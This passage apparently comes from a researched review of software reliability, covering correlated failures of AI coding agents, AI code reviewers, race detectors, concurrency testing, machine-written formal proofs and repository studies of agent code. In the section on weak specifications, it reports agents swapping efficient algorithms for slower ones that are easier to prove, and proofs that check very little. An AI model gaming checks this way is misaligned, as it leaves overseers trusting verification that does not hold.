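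The two versions fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts. Nearly all of this 0.25% joint failure rate comes from the variance. The programmers did not copy from each other or share a teacher, and common training could raise the rate further.

The formula assumes that both versions come from the same pool of authors. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it to authors who work in different ways and so find different inputs hard. Suppose that people and models each fail half the time on their own hardest 1% of inputs and never on the others. If these are the same inputs for both, a person and a model fail together on 0.25% of all inputs. If half of them are the same, the figure is 0.125%, and if none are, it is zero, which is lower than if their failures were independent. So if machine errors do differ from human ones, tests designed around people should work less well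 on machine-written code, but people and models should be more useful for checking each other's work.

### From Knight and Leveson to coding agents

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on people in 1986. According to Ron and colleagues, 27 students at two universities wrote the same program without talking to each other. The program takes points from a radar, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch a missile at an incoming threat. Every version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran them all on a million random inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few types of fault, mainly in the geometry.

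Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 48 programs that passed the 200 tests, 27 never failed on the million inputs. But 429 inputs caused two or more programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

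The failures are more clustered than these totals suggest. The published counts fit a pattern in which 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, while two others shared the remaining ten. The 18 came from different companies' agents and from all three programming languages. Most of the shared failures involved two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

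The two circles can differ greatly in size. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 can contain them, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the faulty program wrongly reports that the points do not fit. A reviewer who checked only the formula would find it correct, because it does give the circle through three points, but the task requires the smallest circle that contains them.

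A majority vote still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. The improvement is smaller than it looks because one very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting works well against a mistake that only one program makes, but when two of the three programs shared the circle mistake, all 419 failures remained.

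People and agents both struggled with the geometry, which suggests that some parts of the specification are inherently hard. To find out whether they also made the same mistakes on the same inputs, somebody would have to run the human and machine programs side by side. The problem is well known and may have been in the training data of the agents' models, which could make their programs better than usual, more alike, or both.

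### Agreement among models

Nogueira and colleagues looked at many more problems and measured how often pairs of programs failed the same tests. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and on edge cases 71.8% did. The calculation assumes that the tests in each group are equally hard, so the excess includes the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. Programs written separately by people would probably show some of the same excess.

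The choice of model mattered most. A majority vote among three or five programs achieved a little over 40% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, but less than 30% if they all came from one model. Using different programming languages helped slightly. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so a team that asks the same model for a "fresh" version gets a much less independent second opinion than it may think.

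It is less clear whether better models make more independent errors. The stronger models in this experiment had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite on other kinds of task, mainly general questions with fixed answers. On those tasks, more accurate pairs of models gave the same wrong answer more often when both were wrong. The measures differ, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong results. It's also possible that strong models make few easy errors, and that their remaining errors come from misleading questions that every model gets wrong.

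A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting couldn't show which one. Code has an advantage because when two programs disagree on an input, a person can work out the right answer for that input. The danger is that both programs give the same wrong answer, because then nobody has a reason to check it.

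### Models as reviewers

A reviewing model only has to find what is wrong with the first version of the code, not write a second. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that people no longer provide an independent check on agents' code, because they approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, and that AI reviewers should take over. The experiments on human reviewers partly support this criticism. But an AI reviewer is more like the agent that wrote the code than a human reviewer is, so the correlation results are a reason for caution.

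Models may also rate code like their own too highly. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), models judging whether programs were correct tended to overrate model-written code and underrate human-written code. The paper suggests that human code looks less natural to a model, which would fit the finding by Improta and colleagues that human code is less predictable.

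Even so, there is good evidence that AI reviewers find faults people miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on bugs from public projects. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named 71.9% of the bugs in its first five findings, at about $3 per change. Human reviewers had caught 50%, but that figure follows from how the researchers assembled the bugs and doesn't measure people's general ability. The agent found at least 44% of the bugs that people had missed, because even if it found every bug they had caught, the other 21.9% must be ones they had missed. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the researchers' internal projects, which the models are less likely to have seen in training.

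*PROBE* (2026) sorted bugs reported by 14 agent configurations into 33 types and compared them with bugs that the projects' maintainers had fixed. The types of bugs were much more similar from one agent to another than between the agents and the maintainers. The agents reported more local faults, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, while the maintainers' bugs more often involved incomplete handling of inputs or errors in the parts of a program that other programs call. A panel of models helped to decide which of the agents' findings were real, so mistakes shared by the panel and the agents may have gone unnoticed. If the pattern holds, adding a second agent broadens the range of bugs found less than adding a person does.

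Part of the agents' success may come from reading code that human reviewers don't read, which would let them find more errors even if their judgment were no better. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of published research papers. Several noted that the AI had opened the code behind a paper and found errors in the analysis, which they would not expect a human reviewer to do.

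A reviewer's knowledge of the program's purpose also makes a large difference. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small trials with one planted bug in each of five Python functions. Claude found all five textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error or a wrong leap-year rule, every time. When only someone who knew the business could recognise the bug, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. One function estimated interest rates by the wrong method. In all five attempts, the reviewing model flagged something else and called the method correct. A human reviewer without the specification might have done the same, since nothing in the code looked odd.

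*GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot often missed serious and well-known security weaknesses and commented mainly on style and spelling. Tools have improved since then, but *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 300 open-source projects, found that developers adopted 16.6% of the changes AI reviewers suggested, a much lower rate than for human suggestions. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been right.

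The order of the two reviews may also matter. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which people who started from an automated review tended to focus on the code it flagged and searched less elsewhere. They found more minor problems than people who worked alone, but they did not find more serious problems or save time. A person who reads the code before seeing the model's comments would keep more of the independence that makes a second opinion useful.

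The case for AI reviewers is weaker for timing faults. In *PROBE*, 83.9% of the agents' findings needed only a particular input to cause a failure, so at most about one in six depended on anything else, such as the order in which threads ran. One programmer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* complained that automated review catches style problems but misses race conditions that appear under load. This is a single opinion, but any reviewer who reads a small change sees only part of the code that may run at the same time.

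## Tools that search for timing faults or prove their absence

A reviewer usually has to suspect a timing fault before finding it. Some tools don't depend on anyone suspecting a fault, because they watch or control a program as it runs, or check a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Model checkers, such as the one used for CONCUR, don't depend on this either, but the number of states limits them to fairly small programs.

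### Race detection

A race detector looks for accesses to the same memory that nothing in the program puts in order. It relies on a relation called happens-before. One event happens before another in any of these cases:

- Both are in the same thread, and the first comes earlier.
- The first is the release of a lock, and the second is a later taking of the same lock.
- The first is the creation of a thread, and the second is something that thread does.
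- A chain of such steps leads from the first event to the second.

Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other, even if one finished an hour earlier by the clock. The two accesses in a data race are concurrent in this sense.

To track this relation, the detector gives each thread a vector clock, a list with one number for every thread. A thread's own number goes up each time the thread releases a lock. Its other numbers record how far each of the other threads must already have progressed, based on the locks alone.

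Suppose that Anna's deposit uses the bank's lock, but Ben's goes through a newer function that leaves it out. The table shows only the writes, with Anna's number first in each clock:

| Event | Anna's clock | Ben's clock | What the detector does |
|---|---|---|---|
| both threads start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | |
| Anna's thread takes the lock and writes the balance | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | records a write by Anna's thread at 1 |
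| Anna's thread releases the lock | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | stores (1, 0) with the lock |
| Ben's thread writes the balance without the lock | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | reports a data race |

At the last step, the detector compares the recorded 1 with Ben's number for Anna's thread, which is 0. The 0 is smaller, which means that nothing in the program forced Anna's write to come first. If Ben's thread had taken the lock, it would have combined its clock with the stored one by keeping the larger number in each position. The result would have been (1, 1), which shows that Anna's write came first, so the detector would have reported nothing.

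In this run, the deposits happened one after the other and no money was lost. The detector still reported the race, so it needs far fewer runs than a test that fails only when the balance is wrong.

ThreadSanitizer is the most widely used detector. According to *XRust* (2026), the compiler inserts calls to it around the program's memory accesses and lock operations. ThreadSanitizer can therefore check only code that runs. If the unlocked function handles deposits in foreign currency and no test makes such a deposit, the detector does not check the write.

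The detector may miss a race even when both pieces of code run. Suppose Ben's thread writes the balance without the lock, then takes the lock to add a line to a log. If Anna's thread takes the lock after that, the clocks put Ben's write before hers and the detector reports nothing, although the order could be different in another run. Behrang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Dr.Fix* that Uber runs its tests with race detection every day on about 100 million lines of Go code. The system has found more than 8,000 data races in three years. It still finds 5 to 15 new ones a day, some in new code and some because the threads happened to run in a different order.

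The extra work at every memory access slows the program and uses more memory, so teams normally run the detector in testing. A reported race is nearly always a real gap in the ordering of memory accesses, but Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor*, cite studies that found most data races to be benign. Whether a report of a benign race counts as a false alarm depends on how the term is defined. The detector also misses harmful faults that are not data races, such as a deposit that releases the lock between reading the balance and writing it.

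Two faults in a largely machine-written system also fall outside what a race detector looks for, because one was a deadlock and the other involved files rather than memory. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes an automatic bug finder whose developers generated more than 90% of the code with help from language models. In a trial round, one of its services froze after a few hours, and the developers traced the problem to a deadlock between Go locks. Elsewhere, several jobs wrote to the same file, so the system sometimes submitted the wrong one. The developers do not say whether a model wrote the faulty lines, but they found debugging harder because they knew the code less well than if they had written it themselves.

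There is little direct evidence on how often race detectors find faults in machine-written code. In *Small Language Models as Compiler Experts* (2025), small models rewrote ordinary programs to use several processor cores. The results were free of races 82% of the time with a plain request and 91% of the time with a prompt that made the model explore several lines of reasoning. The paper claims that automatic checks catch every incorrect rewrite. Checks that run the code cannot support that claim for inputs and thread orders that nobody tried.

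### Repairing races after detection

Developers at Uber took 11 days on average to close a data race report, and new reports arrived faster than they could handle them. Behrang and colleagues built Dr.Fix, which uses a language model to write the repairs.

The most common race it repaired comes from a missing colon. In Go, `err = task()` stores a result in an existing variable, while `err := task()` creates a new one. A programmer who leaves out the colon in a new thread may overwrite a variable that the original thread is still using. The right repair is to add the colon, because a lock would stop the detector's reports but each thread could still read the other's error message.

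Dr.Fix starts from the detector's report and reduces the code to a skeleton that keeps only the locks, the threads and the variables in the race. It finds the most similar skeleton among those of 272 races that Uber's experts had fixed, and shows the model that example. It then runs the tests for the patched code 1,000 times with race detection on. A developer reviews any patch that passes.

Over 18 months, Dr.Fix produced patches for 224 of 404 races, or 55%, using GPT-4 Turbo. Developers accepted 193 of them, which is 86% of the patches and 48% of the races. The team also tried different configurations on 403 older races:

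| Configuration | Races with a patch that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without examples | 47% |
| GPT-4o, examples chosen by similar text | 50% |
| GPT-4o, examples chosen by skeleton | 66% |
| the same, limited to the functions involved | 39% |
| the same, whole files only | 33% |
| the same, whole files with error messages from failed attempts | 39% |
| o1-preview, examples chosen by skeleton | 73% |

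The 66% comes from trying the functions first and then the whole files, with error messages. Showing the model more code at once made the results worse. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap between the last row and the others may be a better guide to current tools than any single percentage.

The percentages in the table count patches that passed the tests but were not reviewed by developers. By the 3/*p* rule, 1,000 runs give a 95% chance of catching a race that the detector would report in at least one run in 333. They don't protect against a patch that locks each read and write separately, which removes the data race but not the lost deposit. Developers rejected as incorrect some deployed patches that had passed the tests, so human review was still necessary.

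### Random scheduling with a guarantee

A controlled scheduler, such as the one with which Musuvathi and colleagues found their deadlock, picks the order of the threads itself. In 2010, Sebastian Burckhardt and colleagues published a way of picking at random that guarantees a minimum chance of finding a fault. It is known as probabilistic concurrency testing, and it works like this for a program with *n* threads and *k* steps in total:

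1. Give every thread a random priority.
2. Choose *d* − 1 of the *k* steps at random.
3. At each step, run the thread with the highest priority among those that can continue.
4. On reaching one of the chosen steps, move the current thread to the lowest priority.

The depth of the fault, *d*, is the number of ordering conditions that must hold for the failure to occur. The lost deposit has a depth of 2, because Anna's read must come before Ben's write and Ben's read before Anna's write. The scheduler therefore chooses one step at which to change priorities. If Anna's thread starts with the higher priority and the change comes between her read and her write, Ben's whole deposit runs before she writes. Her thread then overwrites the result with £130.

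*Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (2012) gives the guarantee. Each run finds a fault of depth *d* with a probability of at least:

`1 / (n × k^(d-1))`

Roughly, the 1/*n* is the chance that the right thread gets the right starting priority, and each factor of 1/*k* is the chance that a change falls on the right step. For two threads, 1,000 steps and a depth of 2, the minimum is 1 in 2,000. In the bank's case either thread can go first, so the real chance is about twice that. The 3/*p* rule turns the minimum into a number of runs:

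| Threads | Steps | Depth | Minimum chance per run | Runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 2,000 | about 6,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 20,000 | about 60,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 2 million | about 6 million |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 in 2 million | about 6 million |

A fault that appears once in a billion normal runs has the same guaranteed minimum chance of being found as any other fault of the same depth in a program of the same size. The evidence from human-written code is encouraging, since most of the faults that Lu and colleagues studied needed only a few steps in a particular order. The literature reviewed here includes no such measurement for machine-written code, so we are assuming that its timing faults are equally shallow.

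Long programs are the main difficulty, as the last row shows. One remedy is to count only steps that touch shared memory or locks. The 2012 paper goes further and counts only accesses to a few variables at a time, which raises the chance of finding faults that involve few variables.

Random methods have done well against systematic ones at finding timing faults. *Fray* (2025), which describes a tool for controlling threads in Java programs, cites a comparison in which probabilistic concurrency testing found the most faults and a random walk came second, ahead of systematic search. *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) also reports that random methods tend to do better on large programs, and that Amazon and Microsoft use some of them. Researchers have rarely tried these methods on operating system kernels, where Gong and colleagues found faults that had gone unnoticed for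 years.

A language model can also suggest where to look. In *REINS* (2026), an agent reads the program, forms hypotheses about possible faults and restricts the scheduler to orders that would trigger them. On two sets of programs with known faults, it did not find significantly more faults than random search, but it needed far fewer schedules.

A failure found by a controlled scheduler is real, because the program actually ran that way. However, the scheduler's guarantee covers only the inputs in the test, and someone has to supply a rule for distinguishing right results from wrong ones. Most such tools also run one thread at a time, so they cannot reproduce the reordering that makes double-checked locking fail. A race detector can report that fault, because the second thread reads `prices` without taking the lock. A team therefore covers more by running both tools than by doubling its runs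 of either.

### Simulating a whole system

Many timing faults involve several computers rather than several threads. Messages arrive late or out of order, machines restart, and clocks show different times. Deterministic simulation controls these events by running every part of the system inside one program, with a simulated network, disks and clock. Every random choice is generated from a starting number called a seed, so running the same code with the same seed repeats the run exactly.

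Suppose the shop's server asks a payment server to take £50 from Ben's card, and asks again if it has no answer after 30 seconds. A simulated run might go like this:

1. At 0 seconds, the shop sends the request. The simulator picks a delay of 2 seconds.
2. At 2 seconds, the payment server charges Ben and sends its answer. The simulator picks a delay of 29 seconds.
3. At 30 seconds, the shop stops waiting and sends a second request.
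4. At 31 seconds, the first answer arrives.
5. At 32 seconds, the payment server charges Ben again.

This takes only a moment of real time, because the simulated clock jumps from one event to the next. A team can run thousands of seeds overnight, each with its own delays and crashes, and check after each run that nobody has paid twice.

If one seed fails, the developer can rerun it as often as necessary. Adding a log line no longer makes the failure disappear, because writing to the log takes no simulated time. This should also help a coding agent, which gets a failure it can repeat instead of one that appears once a month. But a repaired program may make its random choices in a different order, so a clean run on the old seed is weak evidence that the repair works. The team has to run many new seeds as well.

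Most of the work comes at the start, because every part of the system has to get its time, random numbers and messages from the simulator. A single library that reads the real clock can make a run impossible to repeat. Designing a system this way is much easier than converting an old one. *Fray* applies the same idea on a smaller scale and can repeat a chosen thread order within one Java program without a redesign.

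A simulator can also raise false alarms, for example by producing a disk error that no real disk produces. More seriously, it can miss real faults. If the real network sometimes delivers a message twice and the simulated one never does, even a million runs with different seeds will miss the faults that duplicate messages cause. Published results on machine-written systems are hard to find, so the case for testing them this way rests on how simulation works.

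### What a proof establishes

Testing tools examine some of a program's runs, but a proof can cover all of them. The programmer writes a contract that states what a function requires and what it promises, and a program called a verifier checks that the code keeps the promise. The shop's delivery rule might look like this in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, if delivery normally costs £4:

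```
method Delivery(total: int) returns (charge: int)
    requires total >= 0
    ensures total >= 50 ==> charge == 0
    ensures total < 50 ==> charge == 4
{
    if total > 50 { charge := 0; } else { charge := 4; }
}
```

The arrow `==>` means "implies". Dafny turns each path through the code into a logical statement about every possible total, without running the code. On the first path, the total is above 50 and the charge is 0, which keeps both promises. On the second, the total is 50 or less and the charge is 4. That breaks the first promise when the total is exactly 50, so Dafny rejects the program without a tester having to think of trying £50. If the programmer changes `>` to `>=`, Dafny accepts the program for all totals.

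Dafny finds most simple proofs automatically. In Lean, another such language, the author writes the proof in more detail, and a small program called the kernel checks it. Few projects have used proofs because writing them takes so much skilled work. Models could make a large difference by doing some of that work.

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models thousands of contracts and asked for code and proof together. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the gaps do not measure only the effect of the language.

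Results in Lean have improved quickly since then. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites a test of OpenAI's o3 on VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks. The model's code was correct in 72.6% of cases, its specifications in 52.3% and its proofs in only 4.9%. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, later settled all 189 tasks with a system of cooperating agents built on Anthropic's Fable 5.

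A statement counts as "settled" if it is either proved or disproved. Ganguly and colleagues cite an earlier attempt in which a system from the company Harmonic proved 160 of the statements and disproved 23. The programs in those 23 tasks did not meet their specifications, and nobody had noticed when the benchmark was published.

Ganguly and colleagues then made harder tasks from machine-written code. An agent wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, a tool translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about what the solutions should do. The prover had 30 minutes for each of 2,000 statements and proved 52.7% of them. It did best on statements about edge cases, at 84.1%, and worst on explicit contracts, at 31.0%. The unproved statements may be false, or true but hard to prove. Like false alarms, they make extra work, because the team has to find out whether the code or only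 the proof is at fault.

Whole projects are harder still. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the specifications for 43 multi-file projects and asked for both code and proofs within 90 minutes. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 27 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, and 10 were completed by no agent. GPT-5.5's median run ended with about 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof. The model proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but those it missed tended to depend on the same fact about the whole project, which it had not discovered.

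### When the specification is too weak

A verifier compares the code with the contract and has no other information about the program's purpose. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but its contract requires only a result of at least zero. A function that always returns 0 satisfies that contract, so a verifier will accept it even though it returns 0 instead of 7 for the list `[5, 3, 7]`.

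In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code that a tool then translates into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, which states what must be true of a program's result. Dafny had proved properties such as that these programs would finish, but not that their answers were right. The system's prompt did not ask for `ensures` lines, and most of the programs passed their tests, so the result mainly shows that "99% verified" can mean very little.

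The same team built a stricter system, in which every proof had to refer to a separate specification, also written by a model. Of 1,080 fully verified programs for one set of Rust tasks, 124 (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On a second set, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from wrong tests, as Vempaty and colleagues point out, but weak or mistaken specifications are a likely cause of many. As can happen with tests, a model that misreads the request can write the same mistake into both the specification and the code, and the proof will still succeed.

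People write poor specifications too. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy, some because a model had translated them badly and others because the people who wrote them had left something out. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet, which exposed several errors that manual review had missed. This method cannot detect a specification that can be met but is wrong.

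A specification can also omit important requirements, such as speed. In five cases in *Vero*, an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove correct. The new code met every specification. On a busy server, slower code inside a lock would increase lock contention, but the proof would still hold.

### Faults outside the proof

The best-documented example of a machine-written program with a proof is lean-zip, which compresses and restores files. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), Claude Code contributed to it over about 660 sessions in two months. The program's central theorem is that compressing any data under about a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

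*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which a Claude agent attacked the code using fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. The proofs had been removed so that they would not discourage the search. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, a remarkable result for software of this kind, but it did find two other faults.

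The first bug was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could be labeled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. A very large number could overflow there, causing the runtime to reserve about 23 bytes and then write far more. Every Lean proof about a running program assumes that the runtime works.

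The theorem alone does not guarantee that the compressor's output is smaller than its input or that other programs can read it. A compressor that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the theorem, as long as the decompressor did the same.

Human-written software has shown the same pattern. CompCert is a C compiler whose main stages have been proved correct. When researchers tested it with random programs in 2011, they found no faults in the verified optimisation stages but some in the unverified front end. In both programs, the faults found were outside the parts covered by the proofs.

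The tools that check proofs can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For certain extreme positions, its logical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. From that contradiction, the company's researchers could "prove" anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. This worked only because the proof relied on compiled code, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean lists that extra assumption on request. Ganguly and colleagues accept only proofs whose assumptions are on an approved list, a sensible rule for any team that lets an agent write its proofs.

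### Proofs and threads

Proofs about timing need a different kind of contract. A natural promise for a deposit is this:

`ensures balance == old(balance) + amount`

Here `old(balance)` is the balance when the function started. If Anna pays £30 into an account of £100, the contract requires a final balance of £130. But if Ben's £50 arrives in the meantime, the correct balance is £180, which violates the contract although nothing has gone wrong. A usable contract must cover all the threads together, for example by requiring that whenever the lock is free, the balance equals the opening amount plus every completed deposit. The proof must then show that no thread can break this rule at any step.

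People have produced proofs of this kind for demanding software, including a concurrent operating system kernel called CertiKOS. Recent results provide little evidence about whether models can do the same. Ganguly and colleagues used single functions that keep no data between calls, and Ye and colleagues list concurrent protocols as the main type of program missing from *Vero*. So far, the rapid progress in machine-written proofs has come almost entirely from programs in which no two threads access the same data.

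## Observations and surveys of software in use

Projects on GitHub keep a record of who changed each line of code and when, including after the code was accepted. An author usually proposes a change as a pull request, which others can review before someone merges it into the shared code. Several research teams have used these records to compare pull requests from coding agents with those from people.

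### Telling agents' changes from people's

Coding agents often leave traces that identify their work. OpenAI's Codex agent (not the older model of the same name) puts its work on branches whose names start with `codex/`. Devin has its own account, and Claude Code can add a line that lists Claude as a co-author. AIDev, a public dataset of more than 900,000 agent pull requests up to August 2025, relies on such signs to identify agents' work.

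Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, checked the reliability of the AIDev dataset's attributions by inspecting 325 merged pull requests that it attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, a person and an agent had both contributed in 22%, and a person had made all the substantive changes in 6%. The history of the rest was unclear.

The "human" label is harder to check, because a programmer who pastes in code from a chatbot leaves no trace. Suppose that 2% of human changes and 4% of machine changes need a fix, but that models wrote half of the changes labelled human. The researchers would then measure a rate of 3% for the "human" group and 4% for the machine group, so the machine rate would appear to be a third higher instead of double. Xia and Miller (2026) acknowledge in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* that hidden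 AI use may make their two groups look more alike than they are.

### How often people and agents come back to fix a change

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for repairs made within 30 days of 4,505 merges of agent-written code. For 22.9% of the merges, they found a later pull request that was tagged "fix" and edited at least one of the same files. They then judged whether each of these pull requests repaired the earlier change, labeling a sample themselves and using Claude Opus 4.8 for the rest. Only 4.5% of the merges had a verified fix, so counting every later fix to the same file would have overstated the repair rate about fivefold.

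Among changes merged in the same period, 74 of 2,012 by agents (3.7%) and 95 of 4,063 by people (2.3%) needed a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The same agent opened 70% of the pull requests that fixed agents' merges, so working habits may explain part of the gap. Someone who can quickly ask an agent for another pull request may merge early and fix mistakes later, whereas a colleague would have corrected them before merging.

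Xia and Miller followed individual lines in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They compared how fast agent and human lines of the same age changed within the same project, adjusting for file type. Agent lines changed 11% faster overall, a difference well within the range of chance. But commits that fixed bugs changed agent lines 51% faster, with an interval of 6% to 116%. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. A repair often alters correct lines around the faulty one, so these percentages are not fault rates. Reverts, which undo a change completely, were 42% more frequent for agent lines, but they were so rare that the true rate could be anywhere from about half the human rate to three and a half times it.

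By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found a difference in agents' favor. It compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, using a method called SZZ, which takes the lines changed by a bug fix and attributes the bug to the earlier commit that last changed them. In every quarter, a slightly smaller share of agents' pull requests than people's contained a commit that SZZ linked to a bug. The difference was statistically significant in only one quarter, and small even then.

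Differences in the tasks may explain much of this disagreement. The researchers matched the numbers of pull requests in each project and quarter, but not the kind of work. Documentation was the agents' most common task in their data, and changes to documentation are very unlikely to crash a program. They also identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "resolve", which would include a commit that fixed a spelling mistake. The two results that show more repairs to agents' code come from closer comparisons, but the lower ends of both intervals are near no difference.

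### How the method can decide the result

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues studied whether agent code changes sooner than human code for any reason. They followed about 649,000 lines in 215 projects. When they weighted every pull request equally, agent lines changed at 0.83 times the human rate. When they weighted every line equally, a few enormous pull requests dominated the result and the difference was no longer significant.

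Some seemingly minor choices of method had large effects on the results. Projects often store copies of other people's libraries, and replacing a library changes all its lines at once. About a third of the human lines were in such copies or in files that tools had generated, compared with under 4% of the agent lines. When these lines were included, the share of human lines that later changed was 50% instead of 30%. In another test, the researchers sorted commits by keyword and used "auth" to identify security work. The keyword also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits, which made agents' code appear to attract far more preventive work than it did.

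The same team then varied nine such choices in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). When they treated every line as independent, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. But lines from one project often change together in a single commit, and after the team allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Applying Xia and Miller's design to their own data, they also found no significant overall difference, but the result about extra bug fixes depended on how they classified the commits. The evidence for more repairs is therefore suggestive, and it comes mostly from agents of 2025 and early 2026.

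### Which faults agents introduce

The repository studies provide little evidence about new kinds of fault. Xia and Miller sorted corrective work into ordinary bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, and found similar proportions for agent and human code. They concluded that people correct agent code more, but not differently. Three categories are too few to show that the corrections don't differ, since a call to a nonexistent function and a race condition would both count as ordinary bugs.

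For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis before and after each of 302,600 commits by AI tools in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects, and kept only the warnings that a commit had added. Of these 484,366 warnings, 89.3% concerned code smells, which make code harder to maintain but not necessarily wrong. Between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits added at least one warning, depending on the AI tool. Without the same count for human commits, these figures cannot show whether AI and human commits differ.

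One of their cases resembles the hallucinated objects described earlier. In Intel's camera software librealsense, GitHub Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, but never defined it. The script failed with an error whenever it reached that line, but such a mistake can remain if nobody runs the line, and this one stayed in the project for three weeks before a maintainer added the definition.

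Xia and Miller found that, per line of source code, agents' commits added 1.14 times as many Semgrep security warnings as people's, and 1.51 times as many of the most serious warnings. Some of these warnings will be false positives.

### Why recent faults seem short-lived

Researchers can measure how long a fault lasted only after somebody has found it. Suppose that a project's programmers introduce ten faults at the start of every year. Six come to light after six months, and the other four after six years. At the end of 2026, the records would look like this:

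| Year introduced | Faults in the code | Found so far | Average lifetime of those found | Share of those found within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 | 10 | 2.7 years | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 6 | 0.5 years | 100% |

The programmers and their tests are no better in 2024 than in 2018. The four long-lived faults from 2024 are still in the code but do not appear in the records until 2030. Statisticians call such data right-censored, because observation stops before some of the events happen.

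The Linux kernel shows the same pattern on a large scale. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 kernel bugs whose fixes carry a `Fixes:` tag that identifies the commit at fault:

| Year introduced | Average lifetime | Share found within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9.9 years | 0% |
| 2014 | 3.9 years | 31% |
| 2018 | 1.7 years | 54% |
| 2022 | 0.8 years | 69% |

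Qu warns that censoring distorts the averages, but it also distorts the last column, which Qu treats as a fair comparison and a sign of real progress. That column gives a share of the bugs found so far, and the total for 2022 does not yet include the bugs that take longest to find. The 0% for 2010 is also hard to believe. Kernel developers surely found some of that year's bugs within a year, and they probably seldom used the tag at the time. Better tools may well have helped, but this table cannot show by how much.

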